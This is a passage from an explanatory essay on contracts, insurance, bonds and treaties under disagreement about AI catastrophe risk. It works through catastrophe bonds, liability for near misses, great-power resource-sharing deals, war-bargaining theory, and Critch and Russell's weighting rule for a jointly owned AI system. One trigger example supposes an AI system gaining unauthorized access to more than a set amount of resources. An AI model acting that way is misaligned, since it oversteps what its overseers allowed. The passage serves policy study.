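Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but drafters would have to know in advance which events signal a catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments about who was responsible, but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil think an early bond might combine the first two, moving money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. That could take even longer to pay out than the pandemic bonds did.

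Developers are also an odd choice of sponsor if the aim is to trade on disagreement. A sponsor gains when it thinks the trigger is more likely than investors do, but a developer probably thinks its own systems are safer than outsiders believe. Even a developer that accepted the 2% figure would be paying about $12 for every $2 it expected to receive. It would also have little need for the money, since Anthropic alone agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, at least three times the initial cover for the whole industry. A government or charity that feared an AI disaster would be a more natural sponsor.

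Reti and Weil hope the bonds would also make developers more careful. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and those with worse ratings would pay more. This would have little effect at the initial size, because a developer with $100 million of cover would save only $4 million a year by moving from the highest price to the lowest. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar adjustment for harms from today's systems, in which developers of riskier and less predictable systems would pay more to raise money.

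### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Regulators could require developers to carry insurance to get a licence, as they do for nuclear plants. Insurers could not take on unlimited losses, so the government would have to cover damage above some limit and decide what to charge for doing so. Suppose developers must insure against the first $10 billion of damage, and disasters that exceed this limit cause another $200 billion of damage on average. An official who put the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1% would charge $2 billion a year for the guarantee, while one who put it at 0.01% would charge $20 million. Charging nothing would amount to assuming the risk is zero, and would leave developers with less reason to reduce it.

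Weil has also proposed changing liability law to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, which he discusses in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). A court could then add punitive damages if a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a much larger one, for which nobody could have paid compensation.

Suppose a released system has a flaw with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an uninsurable disaster, with harm valued at $10 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, so ordinary damages would cost the developer only $1 million on average. To make the developer bear the full risk, the court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because a 1% chance of paying $100 billion costs $1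 billion on average.

A sceptical developer might accept such a law more readily than a tax, because it does not expect the accident to happen. But a developer that puts the chance of the smaller accident at 0.01% expects to pay only about $10 million, so it has little reason to take more care. The law would therefore have the least effect on the most confident developers, who may be taking the greatest risks. Compulsory insurance would help, because the developer would pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate rather than its own. However, an insurer would need to be able to pay $100 billion, and many are now trying to avoid much smaller AI claims.

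The court would also need evidence of how large the original risk was. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the judge used probabilities that the two sides had written down before signing. A developer that knew a court might do the same would have a reason not to write its estimates down. And if the worst disaster came without a smaller accident first, there would be no earlier harm to sue over.

### When nobody is left to collect

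Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, so an insurer could sell it for almost nothing. A developer's premium would therefore not rise if its systems became more likely to kill everyone but no more likely to cause smaller disasters.

Low yields on AI catastrophe bonds would also not show that investors thought extinction unlikely. An investor who fears extinction has no particular reason to avoid the bonds, because any other investment would be worthless too.

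In *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that a company that risks people's lives without being able to pay for the damage is in effect stealing from them. It should therefore compensate everyone it endangers while they are still alive. The company would pay early, as in the prepaid personal bets, but recipients would owe nothing if the world survived.

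One commenter estimated the bill. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, used superforecasters' 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, and spread the payments over 77 years. With world output at about $105 trillion, that comes to roughly $100 billion a year. The same method gives very different bills for the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project:

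| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Yearly bill for all developers | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics' final median) | $33 billion | $4 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' estimate) | $104 billion | $13 |
| 20% (concerned group's final median) | $5.5 trillion | $680 |

Leading developers could perhaps afford the first bill, but the last is about 5% of world economic output and would amount to a ban. The buyer and seller of a catastrophe bond can disagree about the probability of a disaster, as long as they agree on a price. Apocalypse insurance requires a single probability for everyone, and commenters pointed out that there are no past apocalypses to calculate it from and no market that would reveal it.

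Another commenter noted that people want very different amounts of money to accept the same risk. The commenter said they would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that no amount would be enough if they already had $50 million. If everyone at risk had to consent, a single rich person could block the scheme.

Soares allowed that developers might pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI would create. The commenter who had worked out the bill saw this as a large loophole. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% and carry on as before, because the 1% it gave up would be worth far more than $100 billion a year on paper.

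Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he was making a point about principle. He did not expect any country to adopt the proposal, and he favours an international shutdown of advanced AI development instead. Without everyone's consent, a government would have to choose the probability and impose the charge. People who thought its estimate too low would bear a risk for a price they had never accepted, and a developer that thought it too high would have a reason to move to a country with a lower estimate.

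## Resource-sharing deals between great powers that each expect to win

Two great powers racing to build advanced AI could agree in advance to share the gains, whichever builds it first. The deal appeals to both because neither knows who will win. Disagreement about the odds can make this kind of deal impossible, even though it made the contracts with triggers easier to sign.

### Sharing the prize before anyone has won it

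Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a resource-sharing deal between the United States and China. In the model, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both sides agree on each country's odds of winning.

Each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so the model measures its satisfaction by their base-10 logarithm. 10,000 units are worth 4, and 1 unit is worth 0. A state that wins with probability p can expect 4p from racing. A guaranteed amount r is equally good if log r = 4p, or r = 10^(4p). At even odds, r is 10², or 100 units. Each side would accept anything above 100, so the surplus is 10,000 − 200 = 9,800 units.

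| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

An equal split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

The gain comes from shared uncertainty, as in fire insurance. Forethought notes that none of the deals in its paper depends on disagreement about the odds. The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the states value resources logarithmically. If they valued every unit equally, each would want about 5,000 units at even odds, and there would be no surplus.

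In the model, the two sides also have a reason to sign early. Suppose the odds are even today, and news next year will move them to 90% for one side or the other. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,020 whichever side the news favours. Forethought shows that, in general, waiting for news reduces the expected surplus. Rational people cannot expect their own estimate to drift in a particular direction, and a movement towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal movement away from it increases it. The side that is ahead may want to wait for better terms, but the other can offer it part of the surplus that waiting would destroy.

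### When each side is confident of winning

Forethought's formula can be extended to the case where the two sides disagree about the odds, which Forethought does not work out. If each side gives itself a 95% chance of winning, each demands about 6,310 of the 10,000 available units, so no fixed split is acceptable to both.

Ruling out a deal takes extreme overconfidence. If each side gave itself a 90% chance of winning, their demands would add up to 7,960 and they could still agree. If both are equally confident, a deal becomes impossible only when each puts its own chance above roughly 92%.

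A fixed split is unattractive to a confident state because the state would give up most of its winnings in the outcome it thinks most likely. The two could instead agree that the winner will give the loser 500 units. A state that is 95% sure of winning would have an expected utility of 0.95 × log 9,500 + 0.05 × log 500 = 3.91, which is as good as a guaranteed 8,200 units, compared with 6,310 for racing without a deal. Both sides gain, and a state would refuse only if it were more than 99% sure of winning.

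Each side expects to win and hand over 500 units, but 500 units matter little to a state with 10,000 and a great deal to a state with 1. However, the winner still keeps 95% of the prize, so both sides have almost as much reason to race as before. The deal also relies on the winner handing over the units when nobody can force it to.

### Mutual optimism as a cause of war

Political scientists use the term "mutual optimism" for a similar problem, in which two states go to war because each expects to win. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars destroy lives and resources, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting.

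In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives them more than that. If each is certain of victory, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split satisfies both. The limit is reached when each side puts its chance of winning at 70%, because fighting is then worth $50 to each and only an even split remains. In the extended Forethought model, the limit is about 92% because the states strongly dislike risk. Fearon thinks most leaders dislike gambling when they could lose territory and power.

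Fearon assumes that rational states share a common prior, so if two of them both expect to win, their confidence must come from private information. They could avoid a war by sharing that information, but each may gain by exaggerating its strength or by keeping its plans secret.

Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50% if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the enemy's forces, and it knew how far its own army had improved over the previous decade. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this. A state with a secret lead in AI would face the same difficulty. It could demonstrate its best system to its rival, but that might reveal how to build it.

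Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, defend a model in which two nations have different priors about which of them would win a war fought to the end. Sharing secrets may not resolve this disagreement.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay object that an opponent's willingness to fight is itself evidence about who would win. In their example, two players each roll a die, look only at their own number, and decide whether to pay a small fee to bet that theirs is higher. A naive player would bet after rolling a 4, 5 or 6. But a 4 can at best tie with an opponent who does the same, so betting on it isn't worth the fee. The same reasoning then rules out betting on a 5, and then on a 6, so neither player ever bets, as in Milgrom and Stokey's example.

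Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between two states if they have a common prior, both must choose to fight, and either could settle instead. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the states have different priors.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011) accept the mathematics but reject two of the assumptions as implausible. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* shows that relaxing either one allows sufficiently optimistic states to fight. One of the two is that a single side can impose peace. This would fit an AI race especially poorly, because a state that stops racing does not stop its rival.

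Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, later studied conflicts that either side can start alone. In such conflicts, one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war, and even two pessimistic sides may fight.

In one example, two-thirds of countries are strong and the rest have a hidden weakness. A strong country has a 65% chance of beating a weak one and a 50% chance of beating another strong one, so its average chance of winning is 55%.

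Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize if they fight and gets half the prize if they stay at peace. A strong country that knows nothing about its opponent expects fighting to be worth 45% of the prize, so it prefers peace. But if it expects strong opponents to attack anyway, its choice matters only when the opponent is weak. Fighting a weak opponent is worth 55%, so it attacks. The two could also stay at peace if each expected the other to hold back.

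An offer to share the gains from AI can look like weakness. A state might make one because it fears a catastrophe, or because it secretly knows that it is behind. A rival that cannot tell which may become more confident of winning and demand more.

### How fear of catastrophe weakens a bargaining position

Suppose the race might also end in a catastrophe that leaves each side with 1 unit, as bad as losing, and that a deal would prevent the catastrophe. A state that gives catastrophe a probability c now demands 10^(4p(1 − c)) units. Both sides still put p, their own chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, at 95%, but the worried side puts c at 20% and the sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The worried side's demand falls to about 1,100 units, while the sceptic's is still about 6,250.

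A deal is now possible, with a surplus of about 2,650 units to divide, but the worried side can get at most 3,750 units. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the worried side gets about 2,420 units and the sceptic gets 7,580, even though they are equally confident of winning.

| Chance of catastrophe: worried side, other side | Least the worried side would accept | Least the other side would accept | Worried side's share if they divide the surplus equally |
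|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1% | 6,250 | 6,250 | No deal |
| 20%, 0.1% | 1,100 | 6,250 | 2,420 |
| 20%, 0.1%, with catastrophe much worse than losing | 170 | 6,200 | 1,990 |
| 20%, 20% | 1,100 | 1,100 | 5,000 |

In the third row, catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better than losing. The worse the worried side thinks a catastrophe would be, the smaller the share of resources it can insist on.

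A sceptic about AI catastrophe will more readily promise to halt if a trigger occurs, because it expects never to have to. But the same doubt leads it to demand more in a resource-sharing deal, because it would be giving up a race that it expects to win safely.

The worried side could more than double its share, from 2,420 to 5,000 units, by convincing the sceptic that the danger is real. The sceptic knows this, so it has reason to distrust the worried side's evidence. The worried side could instead pretend to be unconcerned, but if it too demanded 6,250 units, the talks would fail. A government that has spent years warning the public about AI would struggle to keep up the pretence.

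### What race models imply when beliefs differ

Most models of AI races assume that both sides see the same danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that ends both their profits. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between, either can be stable. A worried firm and a sceptical one could disagree about which case they are in.

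*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In the model, winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing is worth 0. A winner that raced instead of pausing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, with harm C to each state. Pausing slows a state down, so in the first example, if one of two equally capable states pauses, the other wins 82% of the time.

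With those settings, a state that puts C above about 1.6 will pause if its rival does, and one that puts C above about 8.9 will pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective cost and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas can be applied with a different C for each state. If the worried state puts C at 10 and the sceptic puts it at 1, the worried state pauses and the sceptic races. The worried state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. The sceptic also has no reason to offer anything for a pause that will happen anyway.

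A different model, in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, asks whether states would keep an agreement once they had signed it. Keeping it is worth 1, winning the race after breaking it is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A state keeps the agreement if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

where d is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that a state would win after being the first to break the agreement. With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state stays in as long as w is below 74%.

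If the two sides disagree about d, the sceptic leaves first. A state that puts d at 20% stays in until w reaches 83%, but one that puts it at 0.1% leaves at 67%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept an equal agreement if it put d at 20%, but would want terms worth about 20% more than equal treatment if it put d at 0.1%.

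These results are sensitive to U. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, winning everything is only 1.08 times as good as getting half, which makes agreements much easier to sustain. Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking an agreement becomes extremely tempting if U is 2 or more.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) does allow beliefs to differ. In its model, developers divide computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety. They can disagree about how much safety a given amount of spending buys, and each knows what the other believes. For example, one might think its spending leaves about a 9% risk of disaster, while its rival thinks the same spending leaves about a 1% risk.

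An outsider who wants to reduce the danger could subsidise either developer's computing. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the worried developer is reliably better only if the gap in beliefs is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster. With a smaller gap, subsidising the more confident developer can be safer. The same is often true when the two disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

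A subsidy to the worried developer puts pressure on its rival, which responds by cutting back on safety. A subsidy to the confident developer gives it a lead and lets it spend more on safety, while the worried developer is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up. These findings come from computer solutions for selected settings, so exceptions are possible. But they suggest that a worried power could make the race more dangerous if it tries to catch up so it can bargain from a stronger position.

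### Keeping a confident side in the deal

A side that becomes surer of victory after signing may gain by leaving. Under the deal that gives the sceptic 7,580 units, the sceptic would prefer racing once its confidence of winning rises from 95% to just over 97%. The worried side would never want to leave, even if it were certain to beat its rival, because a 20% risk of catastrophe would make racing worth only about 1,580 guaranteed units to it, less than the 2,420 it already has. Only the sceptic can therefore credibly threaten to leave, and it could use that threat to demand a larger share.

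Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state about to gain a decisive advantage. It suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, so that neither got far enough ahead to break away. They could also build AI systems that would enforce the deal even against their own builders, or jointly create an enforcement body. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. It also proposes safeguards against unwise deals.

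Most of these methods require each side to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that would let a state prove how it has used them. Quick detection would keep a cheating state's chance of winning close to 50%. Chips that blocked forbidden uses would prevent more violations, but a state that found a way around them could pull far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

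If neither side trusts the other to keep a deal, the side that expects to fall behind may prefer to act first. The online post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this commitment problem, even more than private information, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Shorter agreements would require each side to promise less. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But whichever side was stronger when an AI agreement expired could demand better terms, so both might start racing again as the date approached.

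## A shared AI system that favours whichever owner predicted better

Two powers could also avoid a race by building one AI system together and having it act for both. They would then need to agree on how much weight the system should give each side's goals. AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved that if the owners have different priors, a system that serves both as well as possible must, over time, give more weight to the goals of whichever owner better predicted the system's observations.

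### Harsanyi's theorem and why it needs a common prior

An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that respect their members' unanimous preferences. Suppose each member maximises expected utility (satisfaction averaged over the possible outcomes), the group as a whole does so too, and the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A system shared by two owners with a common prior would therefore maximise

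w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utilities, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights that add up to 1. The owners would only have to bargain over the weights.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that AI researchers who want a system to follow the combined preferences of many people often cite this theorem, and adds in a footnote that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) use an example involving a cake to show what goes wrong when people's beliefs differ.

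Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

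Fixed weights cannot produce it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot assigns a score of 30r to giving Alice the whole cake, 30(1 − r) to giving it to Bob, and 20 to splitting it.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does, whatever the colour |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. Even then, one owner could expect no more than 20.

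The colour plan is a pure bet. If Alice and Bob agreed on the probability of a red cake, Alice would prefer the plan to an even split only if that probability was above 2/3, and Bob only if it was below 1/3.

### How the weights change

Under Critch and Russell's rule, the system multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the system has observed. After observing o, it chooses the action a that maximises

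w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here P₁(o) is the first owner's prior probability of the observations, given what the system has done so far. E₁ is the utility the first owner would expect from the action under their own beliefs. The second owner's terms are defined the same way.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives Alice 90% and Bob 10%. The robot now scores giving Alice the whole cake at 27, splitting it at 20 and giving it all to Bob at 3, so Alice gets the whole cake.

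The proof relies on the owners being able to choose between plans by lottery, so if two pairs of expected utilities are achievable, every pair on the straight line between them is too. Each Pareto optimal plan therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. Each owner's expected utility is a sum over the system's possible observations, weighted by the probability that owner gives to each. To maximise the total, the system must maximise the term for each observation o separately, and in that term the owners' expected utilities given o are weighted by w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). If the owners have a common prior, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and don't affect the choice, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

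The same calculation would suit a system that believed one owner was right about everything, including goals, and was trying to work out which owner that was. Critch calls this idea a fiction, and admits that the result can seem counterintuitive, because an owner gains more say over the system's goals by making better forecasts, and good forecasters need not have good goals.

### A warning sign that one owner expects and the other doubts

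Suppose a worried owner gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing, and a sceptical owner gives it a 1% chance.

| | Worried owner | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Sign appears | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.100, or 95% of the total | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 5% |
| Sign does not appear | 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.400, or 45% of the total | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, or 55% |

The sceptic gains only a little if the sign does not appear, because the worried owner also thought that was the more likely result. Before the result is known, each owner expects to end up with about 55% of the weight. Their expectations add up to about 110% because they disagree about the odds.

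Suppose that the sign appears and the system has to decide whether to halt some AI training. As in the contract between the two states, a halt would cost the sceptic 100 and be worth V to the worried owner. The system halts if 0.20 × V is greater than 0.01 × 100, so V has to be above 5. With equal starting weights and utilities measured in money, this is the same condition under which the two states could have agreed on a price for a promise to halt.

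How the system divides resources depends on how the owners value them, as well as on the weights. If both owners valued resources logarithmically, as in Forethought's model of two great powers, the system would divide 10,000 units in proportion to the weights. After a warning sign, the worried owner would have about 95% of the weight and get about 9,520 units, and the sceptic would get about 480. If both owners instead valued each additional unit as much as the last, the system would give everything to the owner with the larger weight. If no sign appeared, the sceptic would have 55% of the weight and get all 10,000 units.

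### Bets hidden in contracts and treaties

Critch and Russell conclude that a Pareto optimal contract between parties with different beliefs will tend to settle bets between them, even if no one describes it that way. For example, two countries might agree that a joint AI laboratory will follow one country's safety rules if a warning sign appears and the other's if it does not. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiators write contracts that appeal more to both sides. More broadly, they want to make joint ownership attractive enough that nations do not rush to build rival systems. A treaty that permanently fixed each country's votes would lose some of that appeal.

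The theorem does not determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a system that served the first owner and ignored the second would also be Pareto optimal. Each owner will want to do better than it expects to do alone, and a state confident of winning a race will demand a large starting weight.

Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when the allocation is Pareto optimal, which traders keep any wealth in the long run depends on their patience and beliefs. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* models two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility of consumption. Each trader's share of wealth follows the same formula as an owner's weight. In 10,000 simulated histories of 100 periods each, a trader with correct beliefs ended up with almost all the wealth. When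 neither trader's beliefs were correct, the trader whose beliefs were closer to the truth ended up with 92% on average.

A shared AI system could produce equally lopsided results. Suppose the worried owner puts the chance of a warning sign at 20% each year, the sceptic puts it at 1%, and neither ever revises their estimate. Ten quiet years would reduce the worried owner's weight from 50% to 11%. A sign in the eleventh year would raise it to 70%, because one sign cancels out about 14 quiet years. The worried owner would eventually gain nearly all the weight if signs came more often than about once in 15 years, and the sceptic would if they came less often. If the owners instead learned from the evidence, their predictions would probably converge and the weights would shift less.

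The rule is therefore risky for someone who fears a rare disaster. The worried owner could be right about the danger and still have little influence over precautions during the quiet years. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the apocalypse will arrive tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure that they won't. The system would favour Alice if they came, but that would help her only if it still had time to do something useful. If a catastrophe killed everyone without warning, the extra weight would be worthless to her, as would the winnings from an ordinary bet on extinction.

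### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid representing a frozen lake, and each owner has a different goal for it. The first owner believes that every move works as intended. The second believes that the ice is slippery and one move in five goes wrong.

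The researchers first put the agent on a grid where every move worked. It set off towards the second owner's goal. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of the second owner's weight to the first's by 0.8. After eight successes, the ratio had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first owner's goal.

On slippery ice, the agent's first move took it off course. The first owner had given that outcome zero probability, so their weight immediately fell to zero. It could never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. An owner of a real system would be wise to give every conceivable observation at least a small probability.

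Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expected reward as the agent moved, since an owner who expects little more from the system may want to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point the agent reached, using the losing owner's beliefs about the ice. On the reliable grid, the second owner's expected reward was high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On slippery ice, the first owner could see after one move that the agent would never reach that owner's goal. Neither owner could leave in the experiment, so it shows when an owner might want to leave but not what the owner would then do.

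### If one owner knows more or misstates its beliefs

The theorem assumes that the owners' priors are common knowledge and that each has already considered the other's view and still disagrees. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. As in the no-trade theorem, an owner who learns that the other has private evidence may no longer want the bet.

Suppose the sceptic's 1% rests partly on unpublished test results, and the worried owner would lower its estimate from 20% to 3% after seeing them. If 3% is correct, the worried owner will end up with 46% of the weight on average if it signs without seeing the results, and just over 50% if it sees them first and the system uses its new estimate. Critch suggests that an owner in this position might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for the other's information, but does not specify how the two would arrange the trade.

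Owners may also misstate their beliefs, a problem that Critch lists as unsolved. In the example with equal starting weights, the worried owner could claim to give the sign a 6% chance instead of 20%. This would lower its weight from 95% to 86% if the sign appeared, but raise it from 45% to 49% if the sign did not. Calculated with its real estimate of 20%, the owner's expected weight rises from 54.8% to 56.1%. However, the lie also works against the owner, because the system uses an owner's stated beliefs to judge which actions serve that owner. If the worried owner understated its worry, the system would take fewer precautions on its behalf.

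An owner could gain even more by tampering with the evidence. In the example, the sceptic holds 55% of the weight if the system sees no warning sign and 5% if it sees one, so a sceptic that controls the laboratories has a strong reason to hide the sign. The theorem doesn't cover this moral hazard because its owners choose the system's policy at the start and then do nothing. Critch and Russell say that future models should include owners who keep some control.

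### If the losing owner can leave

Critch and Russell expect contracts that settle bets to help negotiations only if the parties remain willing to uphold them afterwards. Forethought's model illustrates how demanding that condition is. After a warning sign, the sceptic values its 480 units as much as a 67% chance of winning everything in a race. It would leave if it could and thought its chance of winning was higher than 67%. But the sign might also convince it that racing was dangerous, which would make it more likely to stay.

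Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, study bets between parties who can walk away. They consider only arrangements that nobody would ever gain by leaving for good. In their model, every party's consumption stays above a minimum, even if one party is permanently too pessimistic about how long good times will last. The mistaken party survives because the others have to leave it enough to make staying worthwhile.

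The owners of a shared AI system could agree on a similar floor. In Forethought's model, a sceptic with an 80% chance of winning a race would stay for about 1,600 units, so the owners could guarantee each side at least a 16% share, whatever the system observes. The bet would be smaller, but this sceptic would have no reason to abandon it.

Confident parties can make only small bets of this kind. In Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default*, traders who break a promise can never trade again, so lenders limit each trader's debt to what the trader would repay to avoid exclusion. Exclusion deters optimists less because they overestimate how long good times will last. In one set of calculations, their borrowing limit is 5% to 10% of a year's income, compared with at least 39% for pessimists. Similarly, a state confident of winning an AI race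 alone has less to fear from losing its partner, so the partner cannot trust it to honour a large loss.

### Attractive in advance, unequal later

In *TASRA*, a survey of ways AI could harm society, Critch and Russell (2023) return to the theorem and describe a conflict between successful negotiation and fairness. They imagine an AI mediator, Medi, helping Alice and Bob agree on how to control a powerful system. Medi could win Bob's consent with a plan that might turn out terribly for him in a way he cannot foresee, which seems unfair to him. But if Medi proposes only plans that will treat both equally over time, those plans may look worse to Bob, and he may walk away.

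The warning sign example shows how the two aims diverge. The table gives the weights of the worried owner and the sceptic, in that order.

| Agreement | Weights if the sign appears | Weights if it does not | Weight the worried owner expects | Weight the sceptic expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shifting, but never beyond 80% | 80%, 20% | 45%, 55% | 52% | 55% |
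| Shifting without limit | 95%, 5% | 45%, 55% | 55% | 55% |

The last agreement looks best to the worried owner and about as good as any to the sceptic, but it also allows the most unequal result. Someone who gave the sign a 5% chance would expect the worried owner to end up with 47% of the weight, whereas the worried owner agreed because it expected 55%. A limit of 80% protects the sceptic from a near-total loss and lowers only the weight that the worried owner expects to get.

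According to *TASRA*, the only way to remove the conflict is to remove the difference in beliefs. It suggests that mediation tools might help people understand each other well enough to start doing so. If the owners came to agree fully, the deal would no longer appeal to them as a bet, so they would need another reason to share a system, such as avoiding a dangerous race.

Two recent results suggest that a planner cannot avoid the difficulty by adopting a single view. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who may each find several sets of probabilities equally plausible. If no set is among everyone's most plausible, a planner who follows all unanimous preferences has to ignore some people's preferences altogether. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second requirement, that society may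 rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one person does. Under both requirements, society can respect everyone's preferences only if they all share one prior. Critch and Russell's system judges each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, so it ignores neither owner at the outset, but it may end up nearly ignoring whichever owner predicted badly.

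## Whether a deal that rests on someone's error counts as a gain

The worried owner and the sceptical owner of a shared AI system each expected about 55% of the weight in its decisions, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Many belief-contingent contracts have the same flaw. If one state gives a trigger a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, at most one of them has the odds right. Economists usually treat consent as good evidence that a trade helps both sides, but it is weaker evidence when the sides consent for contradictory reasons.

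*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* illustrates this with two trades that have the same mathematics. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. An onlooker has no grounds to tell either of them they are wrong about what they like. In the second, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-in-three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with about $1.33, although they have only two dollars between them.

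### The pillow bet

Ann and Bill only move money around, but a bet can also destroy something. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) describes a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they would share the $50 cost of a new one.

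Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55. Together they were certain to lose $50, because the $100 would only pass from one to the other and the pillow would be ruined.

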